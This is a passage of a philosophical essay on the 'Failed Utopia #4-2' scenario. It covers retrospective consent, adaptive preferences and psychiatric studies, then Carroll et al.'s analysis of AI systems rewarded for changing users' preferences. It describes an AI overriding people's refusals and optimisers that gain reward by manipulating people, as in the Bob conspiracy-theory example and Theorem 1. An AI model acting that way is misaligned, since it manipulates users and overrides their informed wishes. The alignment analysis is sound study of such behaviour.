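People the AI creates to suit its world, like the verthandi, raise a further difficulty. The woman in Stephen's cell would not exist without the plan, so the plan can't have made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which became famous largely through Parfit's work.

In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a healthy child, but it will be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. If the first child's life is worth living, he can't complain that his mother should have waited, since he would then never have existed. Most people still think Deborah should wait. They must believe either that a choice can be wrong even if it is worse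 for no particular person, or that you can wrong a person without making them worse off.

Strictly speaking, this also affects the children on Mars. The AI's plan changed who could have children with whom, so none of them would have existed without it. But an ordinary child might grow up to hate Mars, whereas an AI that designs people from scratch can choose what they will want and so be sure of their approval before they exist.

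If approval from the people a plan creates could justify the plan, an AI could justify almost anything by creating enough supporters. Suppose that eight billion people would refuse a future, but the AI goes ahead anyway and creates eighty billion people who love it. A referendum held afterwards would be about 91% in favour even if all of the original eight billion still objected. The newcomers would vote sincerely, but their votes couldn't show that the AI had been right to create these people.

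People who would have been right to stop the AI's plan could still be wrong to reverse it. The woman in Stephen's cell didn't exist before the change, but she does now, and her wishes matter because she has feelings and a future like anybody else. If a ship arrived the next morning to take every man home to his wife, it would leave behind on Mars billions of women who were less than a day old and had done nothing wrong.

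## When later approval shows that a change was good

Suppose that ten years after an AI moved people to Mars, most of the settlers say they are glad it did. They might say so even if the move was not good for them, so how much their approval proves depends on what else could explain it.

Suppose the visitor starts by thinking that the move is equally likely to have been good or bad for the settlers, and that 90% of them would be glad of a good move. One settler then says that he is glad. By Bayes' rule, how much this should change the visitor's mind depends on how many settlers would have been glad of a bad move:

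| Share who would be glad of a bad move | Visitor's confidence that the move was good |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the visitor could interview every man on the planet without learning whether the move was good. That row applies when an AI can make people equally glad of any future.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes tells himself that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to question whether we should judge a society by how far people get what they want. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, a utilitarian who counts satisfied wants has to say that the fox loses nothing when somebody fences them off. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the standard when a lack of options may already have shaped them.

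Elster called the fox's attitude an adaptive preference. People form one when they stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, they are reacting to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people also end up content, but by deliberately training themselves to want less, as a Buddhist might.

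In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Ben Colburn attributes the difference to what he calls covert influence, which can shape what people want only if they are unaware of it. The fox can hardly go on believing the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are too high. But someone who meditates in order to want less can know exactly what they are doing.

The AI tells Stephen on the first night how it expects his feelings to change, so if he falls in love with his new partner, the influence isn't covert in this sense. But he might gradually decide that he and Helen were never well suited, because missing her hurts and he can't get back to her. He would then be doing what the fox does, and his claim to be better off without her would be very weak evidence that he is.

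Elster objects that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Hugh Breakey discusses this alongside a separate criticism from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who developed the capability approach, which judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women in a desert region of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They expressed no anger about these conditions until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum can say that something was wrong without knowing how their earlier contentment arose, because they lacked things on her list of what everyone needs for a decent human life, which includes health, bodily safety and some control over one's surroundings.

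Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), is more cautious about calling a preference suspect. She requires that it be inconsistent with basic flourishing, that the person formed it in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and that we expect it to change if conditions improve. She doesn't assume that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who accepts a harmful custom because she could not otherwise marry may be making a sensible choice among bad options.

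Khader's last condition resembles what the AI tells Stephen, since both involve a prediction that people's wishes will change once they live differently. But an aid worker who relies on Khader's account has to show that the new living conditions are better by a standard that doesn't depend on the changed wishes. Khader also wants outsiders to work with the people concerned to identify what is wrong. The AI has predicted Stephen's side of that conversation and doesn't care about the outcome.

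In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to using accounts like these to dismiss people who say that their lives are going well. Many disabled people say they are no worse off for being disabled, and others often reply that these people have merely adapted. Barnes thinks this reply assumes its own conclusion, because we would look for a special explanation of their contentment only if we had already decided that disability is bad. People could once have used the same reasoning to dismiss anyone who was happy to be gay.

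Circumstances shape the views of non-disabled people too. A man who has always walked may struggle to imagine a good life without walking. Stephen's refusal likewise came from the marriage and planet he happened to have. If we distrust the settlers' approval because their surroundings produced it, we should also question the refusals of people on Earth.

### Consent that comes afterwards

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see they were right. He called this "future-oriented consent". For adults, he relied more on what fully rational people would agree to in advance as insurance against their own weakness or mistakes. This standard does little to justify the AI's actions, since Stephen would have refused the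 change even if he had fully understood it.

Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who also taught law, applied later consent to psychiatric hospitals in *Mental Health and Law* (1975). Under what he called the "thank you" theory, doctors may treat a patient who refuses if the patient has a severe illness that they can reliably diagnose and treat, and faces serious suffering without treatment. The illness must also have damaged the patient's ability to decide, and a reasonable person would have to accept the treatment. Stone thought such a patient would eventually be grateful. But the doctor has to judge the refusal unsound before treatment, so later thanks can only confirm that judgment. Stephen's refusal does not come from an illness, so the theory would not cover him even if he later thanked the AI.

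In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter accepted that later consent could justify paternalism, but not if the intervention itself had produced the consent. Otherwise a kidnapper could justify the kidnapping by brainwashing the victim into gratitude.

Taken literally, Carter's condition rules out too much. Suppose a woman with psychosis believes that her doctors are poisoning her. They medicate her against her will, the belief fades, and she says they did the right thing. She would never have said this without the drugs, yet most people would trust her more now than before. We need to know whether the treatment restored her ability to judge or merely made her agree, and we can't learn that from her agreement alone.

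Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London tried to separate these possibilities. They tested whether patients could understand and weigh a decision about treatment, then asked them about the decisions doctors had made for them. About a month after admission, 29 of the 35 patients who had regained this capacity (83%) said the doctors had made the right decisions. Of the 49 who hadn't regained it but could answer the question, 20 (41%) said so. The groups were small, and some patients may have agreed in the hope of going home sooner. Still, the researchers could measure recovery without relying on whether patients agreed with their doctors. No such measure exists for the men on Mars, who weren't ill to begin with.

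### What psychiatric patients say afterwards

William Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested Stone's prediction at two American psychiatric hospitals. They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission and 267 of them again some weeks after discharge. Of the patients interviewed twice, 64 said at first that they didn't need to be in hospital. At the second interview, 33 of those 64 (52%) said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 patients who had first said they needed hospital (5%) changed their minds in the other direction.

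But 41% of the patients who said at admission that they didn't need hospital had gone in voluntarily. Of the patients who said this and whom doctors had committed against their will, 61% still thought afterwards that they hadn't needed it. A doctor who told such a patient that they would later agree would have been wrong more often than right.

The researchers considered whether patients were simply in a better mood by the second interview. If so, patients should also have looked back more kindly on how others had treated them, but their ratings of coercion and fairness barely changed. Patients could conclude that they had needed to be in hospital and still resent how they got there. The researchers found little sign that those who felt coerced were grateful. The researchers suspect that people object to commitment partly because it takes away their dignity, and that getting better doesn't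 make up for this.

On an interpretation from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal, but it may show that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. This treats approval as evidence about how much weight the refusal deserved, and it seems approval could be no more than that.

In the largest study of the question, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010), Stefan Priebe, Christina Katsakou and colleagues interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries within a week of admission. They later asked the patients to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and counted anything above 5 as approval. After one month 55% approved, and after three months 63% did. At three months the figure ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and differences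 in age, sex, diagnosis and severity of symptoms didn't explain the gap between countries. Local law or practice may explain it. If so, how many people come to approve depends both on how others treat them and on whether they needed help.

Priebe and his colleagues had three-month ratings from only 1,497 of the 4,651 eligible patients. If everyone they missed had disapproved, the true approval rate would be about 20%, and if everyone they missed had approved, it would be 88%. Neither extreme is likely, since the patients they followed up resembled those they lost in age, diagnosis and symptoms. But people who are furious about their treatment may be less willing to discuss it with a researcher, and comparing the two groups on those traits wouldn't reveal that.

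Some of the people who approve later never objected. In *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, Kjetil Hustoft, Tor Ketil Larsen and colleagues (2022) found that 366 of 1,232 involuntary patients in Norway (29.7%) said at intake that they wanted to be in hospital. Doctors may commit a willing patient because they fear the patient will change their mind and leave. If the share was the same across Europe and all of these patients still approved after three months, they would account for 30 of the 63 percentage points. The other 33 would come from the 70% who had objected, so just under half of the objectors would have changed their minds.

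Approval may not keep rising, either. In a 2009 English study by Priebe's group, researchers interviewed 778 involuntary patients from 22 hospitals and managed to reinterview about half of them a year later. Hustoft and colleagues report that only 40% of those reinterviewed felt their admission had been justified. Patients who disliked their treatment in the first week were also less likely to approve a year later, so early complaints helped predict later views and were not just something to wait out.

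Answers also depend heavily on how researchers word the question. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of South African patients recognized at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had gone. In interviews for *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, many people with long-lasting eating disorders accepted in retrospect that treatment had been necessary, particularly for their nutrition, but viewed it negatively overall.

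Gratitude seems to be more common among young people with anorexia. The review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* cites several papers in which many of them were later thankful that others had intervened, especially those who had good relationships with their carers. Anorexia probably supports Stone's theory best, because the illness makes people refuse food and can kill them.

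For *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge. None thought their admission had been wholly necessary. They believed that support in the community could have prevented it, and some credited their improvement to kind staff and fellow patients rather than to being in hospital. Some of them may still have lacked insight into their illness, as a psychiatrist might argue. But if doctors say that only patients who agree with them have insight, no patient could ever show that a doctor was wrong.

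These results make it risky to tell any particular person "you will be glad later". A substantial minority of patients never agree, and many of those who do agree aren't glad. If an AI moved eight billion people and 63% came to think it was right, about three billion would still think it was wrong. The psychiatric cases should also be unusually favourable to later approval, because illness may have distorted the refusal and doctors were trying to remove the distortion. An AI might predict people's reactions far better than a psychiatrist can, but even a perfect prediction of their approval can't justify more than the approval itself would.

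### Getting used to things

People's spirits often recover after events they dreaded, whether or not the event did them any good. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. In a famous comparison from 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people whom accidents had paralysed, and 22 other people how happy they were on a scale from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.0, the comparison group 3.8, and the accident victims just under 3.0. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the others, and the researchers had not measured anyone's happiness beforehand. The study therefore doesn't show that nothing affects happiness for long, though writers often cite it for that claim.

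Later researchers used surveys of the same people, repeated every year. In 2003, Richard Lucas and his colleagues found that Germans who married became slightly more satisfied with their lives, but on average were back to their earlier level within a few years. Those whose husband or wife died took about eight years to get close to their earlier level. The evidence on disability is less consistent. In 2007, Lucas found that satisfaction dropped and recovered little, whereas a year later Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated that people regain between 30% and 50% of what they lose at first, depending on the severity of the disability.

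The figure for widowhood suggests that a week is very short for a man who has just lost his wife, although real widowers aren't given partners designed to suit them. It also shows why recovery isn't approval. A widow whose satisfaction has returned to its old level still doesn't think her husband's death was good. If we measured only her mood, we would miss that judgment, which matters more. Because people can recover from bad events as well as enjoy good ones, a settler's cheerfulness after ten years may leave the visitor in the second row of the table, barely more confident than before.

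### When a device changes the answer

Deep brain stimulation can already change someone's mood and judgment quickly. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and doctors then adjust the current. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease. With the stimulator on, he could move fairly well, but he became manic, ran up serious debts, and could no longer make sound decisions. Drugs didn't control the mania. Without the stimulation, his judgment returned, but he was bedridden.

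The doctors couldn't find a stimulator setting that left him both clear-headed and mobile. He could live in a nursing home with a clear head and a severe disability, or in a psychiatric hospital, mobile but manic. They asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, when they considered him competent, and he chose to have it on.

He might well have given the same answer with the stimulator on, but it would have counted for much less, because manic people are often delighted with their condition. The doctors needed an answer that the device hadn't influenced, and he gave one, so he had accepted his later state beforehand. If he had chosen the nursing home and the doctors had switched the device on anyway, his high spirits would not have justified their decision.

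We can't always find a neutral state in which to ask someone about a change. Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins (2012) described a man who had a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. As a doctor raised the voltage, he felt happier and happier until it became too much for him. They settled on a lower setting, but the next day he asked for a little more so that he could be happier. The doctor refused because the man's symptoms were already under control and extra happiness wasn't part of the treatment.

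The device was already affecting this man's mood when he made his request, which is a reason to be wary of the request. But switching the device off first wouldn't have helped much, because he would then have answered while severely anxious. Under Carter's condition, we should distrust consent that the intervention produced, but the condition offers no guidance for cases where the person's judgment without the intervention is also impaired.

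### When to trust approval

To judge whether someone's approval of a change is good evidence, we can ask whether they approve by standards they already held. By this test, as in Harman's argument, Stephen's gladness at no longer ageing counts for more than his love for his new partner. Asking whether the approval would have arisen without the change is too strict. It would rule out nearly all approval, because nobody can approve of a life from experience before living it. We can also ask whether people would have approved just as readily of something worse, as users may when they praise an AI for a flattering but mistaken answer. If the settlers would have been equally glad of a bare room, their approval is no evidence in favour of Mars.

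A good way to detect sour grapes is to tell people how their approval arose, give them time to think, and ask again. The fox would have to admit that he never tasted the grapes. Stephen might still love his partner after reading the AI's entire plan, and his approval would then be more credible than the fox's. But this check can fail, because an AI that edits minds could make people keep approving whatever they are told about how their approval arose.

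It also matters whether people can compare what they have with what they might have had. The men who remember Earth can compare Mars with their old lives, which children born on Mars can't do. But none of the men has lived on Earth without ageing, which is the life the AI could have given them instead. Gardner's patients had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because they knew what the hospital was like but not how the same weeks would have gone at home.

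Finally, people have to be free to say no. Elster pointed out that if you're free to do without something you want, necessity can't be what made you want it. People have to be able to complain safely, which is why it helped that Gardner's patients had left hospital and were speaking in confidence to researchers who weren't treating them. They also have to be able to act on their complaints. Stephen can say whatever he likes about Mars, but he can't leave for decades. If a ship left for Earth every week and the settlers stayed, their approval would be much stronger evidence that the move was good.

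People can fail some of these tests and still be right about their own lives. A woman who has been paralyzed for twenty years can't choose to walk again, but if she says her life is good, we should generally believe her. Nobody arranged her paralysis to make her say so, and other disabled people in very different circumstances say much the same. The settlers' approval needs more checking, because the AI that moved them also chose everything around them to make them glad.

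## How optimising for happiness or approval leads there

One route to a mildly unfriendly outcome is to ask an AI to make people happy and forbid the worst ways of doing it. The programmer in "Failed Utopia #4-2" did this and got two divided planets he had never asked for. Another route starts with a plan that sounds more modest, in which people judge the results for themselves and the AI learns to win their approval.

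### A fixed goal and a list of prohibitions

Suppose an AI must choose one of five plans for humanity. It knows how happy each plan would make people on average, scored from 0 to 10, and it picks the highest-scoring plan that its rules allow. The last two scores match those we used for Stephen's life on Mars and for an ageless life on Earth with Helen.

| Plan | Happiness | Would people have accepted it? | Rule that excludes it |
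|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulate everyone's pleasure centres for ever | 10 | No | Don't tamper with minds |
| Tell everyone comforting lies | 9.7 | No | Don't lie |
| Secretly stage-manage everyone's life | 9.4 | No | Don't arrange lives in secret |
| Put men and women on separate planets with new partners | 9 | No | Nobody thought of one |
| End ageing and violence, and leave everyone at home | 8 | Yes | None needed |

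Without rules, the AI would stimulate everyone's brain. The programmer foresees this and forbids it to tamper with minds, so it turns to comforting lies. He forbids lying, and it secretly arranges people's lives. He forbids that too, and it openly separates the sexes. Each rule blocks the plan he meant it to block, but doesn't give the AI any reason to care why people disliked that plan, so the AI moves on to whichever remaining plan scores highest.

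If these were the only five plans, a fourth rule against separating couples would leave only the good one. But a superintelligence could think of many more. It might let every couple stay at home and openly introduce each spouse to somebody irresistible, which would score 8.9. If the programmer forbade that, it might turn to another plan that scored 8.8.

To be safe, he has to exclude every unacceptable plan that scores above 8. If there were 108 such plans and he had foreseen 107 of them, or 99%, the AI would still carry out the last one. The 107 precautions in the story can exclude far more than 107 plans, because a single broad rule can exclude thousands, but broad rules also leave gaps. If 200 unacceptable plans outscored the good one, and his rules had an independent 99% chance of excluding each, they would have about a 13% chance of excluding all 200.

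A more capable AI makes this worse because it can find more plans. The programmer wrote some of his precautions in response to ideas the AI had when it was about as clever as he was. Once it became far more capable, it could think of plans that his list didn't rule out.

The precautions are a large part of why the outcome is mild. Without them, Stephen might have spent eternity with a wire in his head. In the table, each new rule makes people slightly less happy but leaves them with a life closer to one they might have chosen. Nothing guarantees this pattern. A plan to let the present population die out painlessly and replace it with more cheerful people could score 9.2 for average happiness, and an AI without a rule against this plan would choose it over separating the sexes.

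The programmer could subtract points instead of imposing bans. If any plan that broke up marriages lost two points, separating the sexes would fall to 7 and the AI would leave everyone at home. But he would still have to think of marriage first. A rule against doing anything that people would refuse, which he deliberately left out, would exclude all four bad plans without his having to imagine any of them.

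### An AI that people can grade

The programmer's mistake might be a reason not to write down a fixed goal. If we can't list everything people care about, we could let them judge what the AI does and train it to get their approval. This works better if people's standards don't change while the AI is learning to meet them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

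To study such cases, Carroll and his colleagues extended a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process. The standard model has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores what happens. The reward function never changes. The extended model, which they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds a set of outlooks that the person might have, and gives each outlook a reward function of its own:

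> *M* = ⟨*S*, *Θ*, *A*, *T*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>⟩

*S* is the set of world states, *Θ* the set of outlooks, *A* the set of actions, *T* the transition function, and *R*<sub>θ</sub> the reward function of a person with outlook *θ*. An outlook includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI's behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs or moods. Each step goes like this:

1. The world is in some state *s* and the person has some outlook *θ*.
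2. The AI takes an action *a*.
3. The transition function gives the probability of each new state *s′* and new outlook *θ′*, so an action can change the person as well as the world.
4. We can score what happened by the reward function of any outlook, including outlooks the person doesn't currently have.

Because of the last step, a single action can have several scores, and the model doesn't specify which of them counts. A policy is a rule for what the AI should do in each situation. Carroll and his colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by the standards of every outlook the person could come to have. Before an AI can act in such a case, somebody has to choose which scores its objective adds up.

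An engineer can write a single reward function that takes the person's outlook as an input, like any other fact about the world, but must still decide which outlook to use when scoring each step.

The model's definition of influence also doesn't require intent. An AI influences a person if their outlook develops differently than it would have had the AI done nothing, even if the change is a side effect.

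### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories, but an AI that chooses what he sees could turn him into someone who does. At each step it can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he has the influenced outlook at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural one. The two outlooks score the AI's actions as follows:

| Bob's outlook | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
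|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Before he is influenced, Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Once influenced, he always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one, so no policy can satisfy both sets of preferences.

Suppose the AI maximises what Carroll and his colleagues call real-time reward, which scores each step by the outlook Bob has at that step. This seems fair because Bob judges each moment as he lives it. If the AI plans *H* steps ahead and always does nothing, the total reward is 10*H*. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the first step scores −100 and each later step scores 100, for a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1).

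| Steps the AI plans ahead | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 30 | 300 | 2,800 |

Influencing Bob earns the AI more reward once it plans at least three steps ahead. Delaying only leaves fewer steps in which to earn it, and once Bob has changed, stopping would reduce the AI's reward by 100. The calculation counts the natural Bob's protest only once, because Bob no longer objects after the first step.

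Stephen's happiness on Mars follows the same pattern, with an early loss and small gains from then on, so an AI that adds up his happiness over many years will send him there. Unlike Stephen's gains, Bob's come entirely from a change in how he judges.

If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give the first step a much worse score than −100, but the score he needs depends on how far ahead the AI plans. To stop an AI that plans 30 steps ahead, he would have to rate the first step below −2,600, and for 365 steps, below −32,750. Carroll and his colleagues compare exaggerating scores in this way to strategic voting. If the natural Bob may exaggerate to get his way, the influenced Bob may do the same by raising his own scores. The natural Bob then has to lower his again, and so on without end.

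Like Pettigrew's weighted averages, the AI's total assumes that both selves use the same scale. This assumption can lead the AI to choose an action that both outlooks rank lower. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing scores 5 points and influence scores 0 under a person's original outlook. Under the influenced outlook, doing nothing scores 25 and influence scores 20. But over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person first and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The AI therefore influences the person, because both actions score higher under the influenced outlook.

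A hedonist might side with the AI if the higher marks mean the person feels much better, but Carroll and his colleagues would rather respect a wish that every version of the person shares.

Bob's case isn't necessarily a mildly unfriendly outcome. He rates what the AI does, and he could be delighted with it while admitting that his friends have left him and his life has got worse. That would be an ordinary harm, even though he rated the AI highly.

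### Why longer plans favour influence

Bob's numbers may look contrived, but Carroll and his colleagues prove a more general result, which they call Theorem 1. It covers cases with a finite number of states and actions, no element of chance, and two outlooks, where the AI can move the person from the original outlook to the other but can't move them back. In words, if the AI can earn a higher long-run average after influencing the person than it ever could without doing so, then with a long enough plan every optimal policy influences them. In symbols, the condition is that some policy π satisfies

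> *r̄*(π, *s′*, *θ*₁) − max *r̄*(π₀, *s*₀, *θ*₀) > ε

Here *r̄* is the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. *θ*₀ is the person's original outlook, *θ*₁ is the influenced one, *s*₀ is the starting state, and *s′* is the state just after the AI influences the person. The maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person, and ε is some positive number, however small.

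The proof works because getting the person to change takes a fixed number of steps, so the AI loses only a fixed amount by doing it. Afterwards, the AI gains on average more than ε per step compared with any policy that leaves the person alone. Over a long enough plan, those gains must exceed the initial loss.

Bob can go back to his natural outlook, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him. If he couldn't, it would apply easily, since the influenced Bob yields 100 points a step and the natural Bob only 10. A far smaller gap would be enough. If the influenced Bob yielded 10.1 points a step, and changing him still lost 100 points at the first step, influence would raise the total score for an AI that planned at least 1,102 steps ahead, or about three years at one step a day. People on Mars don't age, so an AI that planned for their whole future would score higher by making them even very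 slightly easier to please.

This suggests limiting how far ahead AIs plan. A system that plans only one step ahead wouldn't show Bob his first conspiracy theory, because that step scores −100. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system shows it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube tried longer planning horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile for the system to get people addicted, which takes time.

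In one case that Carroll and his colleagues constructed, influence is the best policy for plans of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. A video site might choose each recommendation separately, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest visit. If it keeps retraining on the results, it can end up behaving much like a system that plans the whole visit.

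### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

If changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, designers have to decide which outlooks should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, Bob starts with his natural outlook.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | What it does to Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the person's outlook at that step | Influences him if it plans at least three steps ahead | It pays to turn people into more generous judges |
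| Final reward | Every step's score by the outlook the person ends up with | Influences him even if there is only one step | What the person thought before the change counts for nothing |
| Initial reward | Every step's score by the outlook the person starts with | Leaves him alone | It can lock people into that outlook, or make them miserable for its sake |
| Natural shifts reward | Every step's score by the outlooks the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | It can't value improvements on how the person would have changed anyway, and may still cause bad influence |
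| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's outlook to develop as it would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | It rules out good influence, such as teaching, and may leave little but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step's score by the person's present outlook | Leaves him alone | It still chooses influence that pays at once, and the AI can't plan |
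| Privileged reward | Every step's score by one outlook that the designers consider correct | Depends on which outlook they choose | The designers have to know which outlook is correct |
| ParetoUD | No total: the AI looks for a policy that no possible outlook rates below inaction | Leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward is the purest version of maximising later approval. If there is only one step and the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories, he ends up influenced and gives that step +100. If the AI does nothing, he stays as he was and gives the step +10. The natural Bob's −100 isn't counted, so influencing him doesn't require later rewards to make up for it.

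Some existing training methods come close to these objectives, though they weren't designed with them in mind. Recommender systems that learn from clicks as they happen resemble real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, so that the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. This resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward in which the privileged outlook is that of a wiser humanity.

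These matches depend on simplifying assumptions. For instance, Carroll and his colleagues assume that the AI can tell a person's outlook from what it observes, and that people with the same outlook change in the same ways. In practice, training mixes the judgments of many people in many moods, and Carroll and his colleagues doubt that such a mixture would happen to strike the right balance.

### Derek the reluctant poet

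Readers who sympathise with Stephen on the first night may find initial reward the obvious choice, because it gives all the weight to the earlier judgment and protects Bob. But Carroll and his colleagues give another example, adapted from Parfit.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He hasn't started, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is living as a poet, he finds that he hates it. An AI that serves his initial wishes will make him a poet and keep him one, because every day of poetry is a success by his original standards. By the standards he has as a poet, each step scores −10, so the total is −1,000 after 100 steps and falls further for as long as the AI keeps encouraging him.

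An AI can make someone permanently unhappy by giving them exactly what they asked for, as when it makes Derek a poet. His life is a regretted choice rather than a mildly unfriendly outcome. Each of the two simplest objectives fails for one of the two men. An AI optimising for real-time reward leaves Derek as he is but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while one optimising for initial reward makes Derek a miserable poet and doesn't change Bob.

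Derek's case also shows how peculiar final reward can be, since the best policy under that objective is to keep him writing until just before the end and then let him stop. Away from poetry, he recovers his old ambition and looks back on his wretched career with approval, so the AI gets a high score by choosing when to ask him.

Optimising for initial reward has other problems too. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts learning what he wants, the AI will keep him one, influencing him again if he happens to drift back to his natural outlook. Regularly asking him what he currently wants might not help, because if he is still influenced, he will ask for more of the same.

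An AI can even fulfil a person's original wish by changing what they want. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This scores 0 under his original outlook, up from −1, but −5 under his new one, because he is disappointed with himself and worried about his health.

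### The cautious objective

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal for avoiding such harm. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if every outlook the person could come to have expects it to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

> EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every *θ* in *Θ*

EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score under outlook *θ*, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one outlook without being worse for another. The objective never adds one outlook's points to another's, so neither version of Bob can gain an advantage by exaggerating.

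One rule lets an AI influence people as long as the result is no worse than inaction from every outlook they have now or might come to have. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking, and the teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

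With Bob, only inaction passes. By his natural outlook, each step of influence scores −100 where doing nothing would have scored +10, a loss of 110, so even a plan that influenced him once in a thousand steps would fail. Moving Stephen to Mars would also fail. We supposed earlier that before the change he values that life at 2 and his old life at 6, so the move would be a loss by his original outlook, however much he came to enjoy it.

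The test covers every outlook that the AI could bring about, including ones it has no plan to create. It could therefore rule out even ending ageing while leaving Stephen with Helen, although he would rate that life at 8. If the AI could persuade Stephen that ageing is sacred, the Stephen who believed this would object, and the AI would have to let him grow old. The more ways an AI has of changing people, the more possible objectors there are and the less it is allowed to do. A superintelligence that followed the rule strictly might be allowed to do almost nothing for anyone.

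Yet ParetoUD can also be too permissive. It allows the AI to frighten Charlie into drinking more water. Under each of his possible outlooks, Charlie would rather drink two units than one, but each comparison holds his anxiety fixed at the level that comes with that outlook. The comparisons therefore leave out the increase in his anxiety, which is the main thing wrong with the plan. Carroll and his colleagues class this result as hard to assess, and I think a person in Charlie's position would be entitled to complain.

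### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. A nudge gets her moving, and once she is energised she rates more nudges +100 and being left alone −100. She then also wants the AI to nudge her in future when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it at the time.

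These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two examples have the same mathematical structure. Many people would side with the energised Diana and with the uninfluenced Bob. If they are right, no objective that depends only on this structure can choose correctly in both cases, because it must recommend influence in both or in neither.

The judgment about Diana is open to dispute, since a trainer who ignores what she says when tired may be treating her like a child. One could also object that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and his colleagues partly accept this second objection but doubt that designers could write down everything relevant for every situation an AI might meet. A system that chooses what millions of people read will affect their hobbies, politics and travel plans, and each kind of influence might call for a different judgment.

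The model combines Bob's beliefs, moods and values into a single outlook, so it doesn't separate persuading him with good evidence from fooling him. If the conspiracy theories were true, the AI would be educating him, but the numbers could be the same. This matters because an outcome is mildly unfriendly only if Bob would have refused it when informed. The model also normally leaves out any outlook that no action could bring about, and the outlook of a perfectly informed Bob may be one of these.

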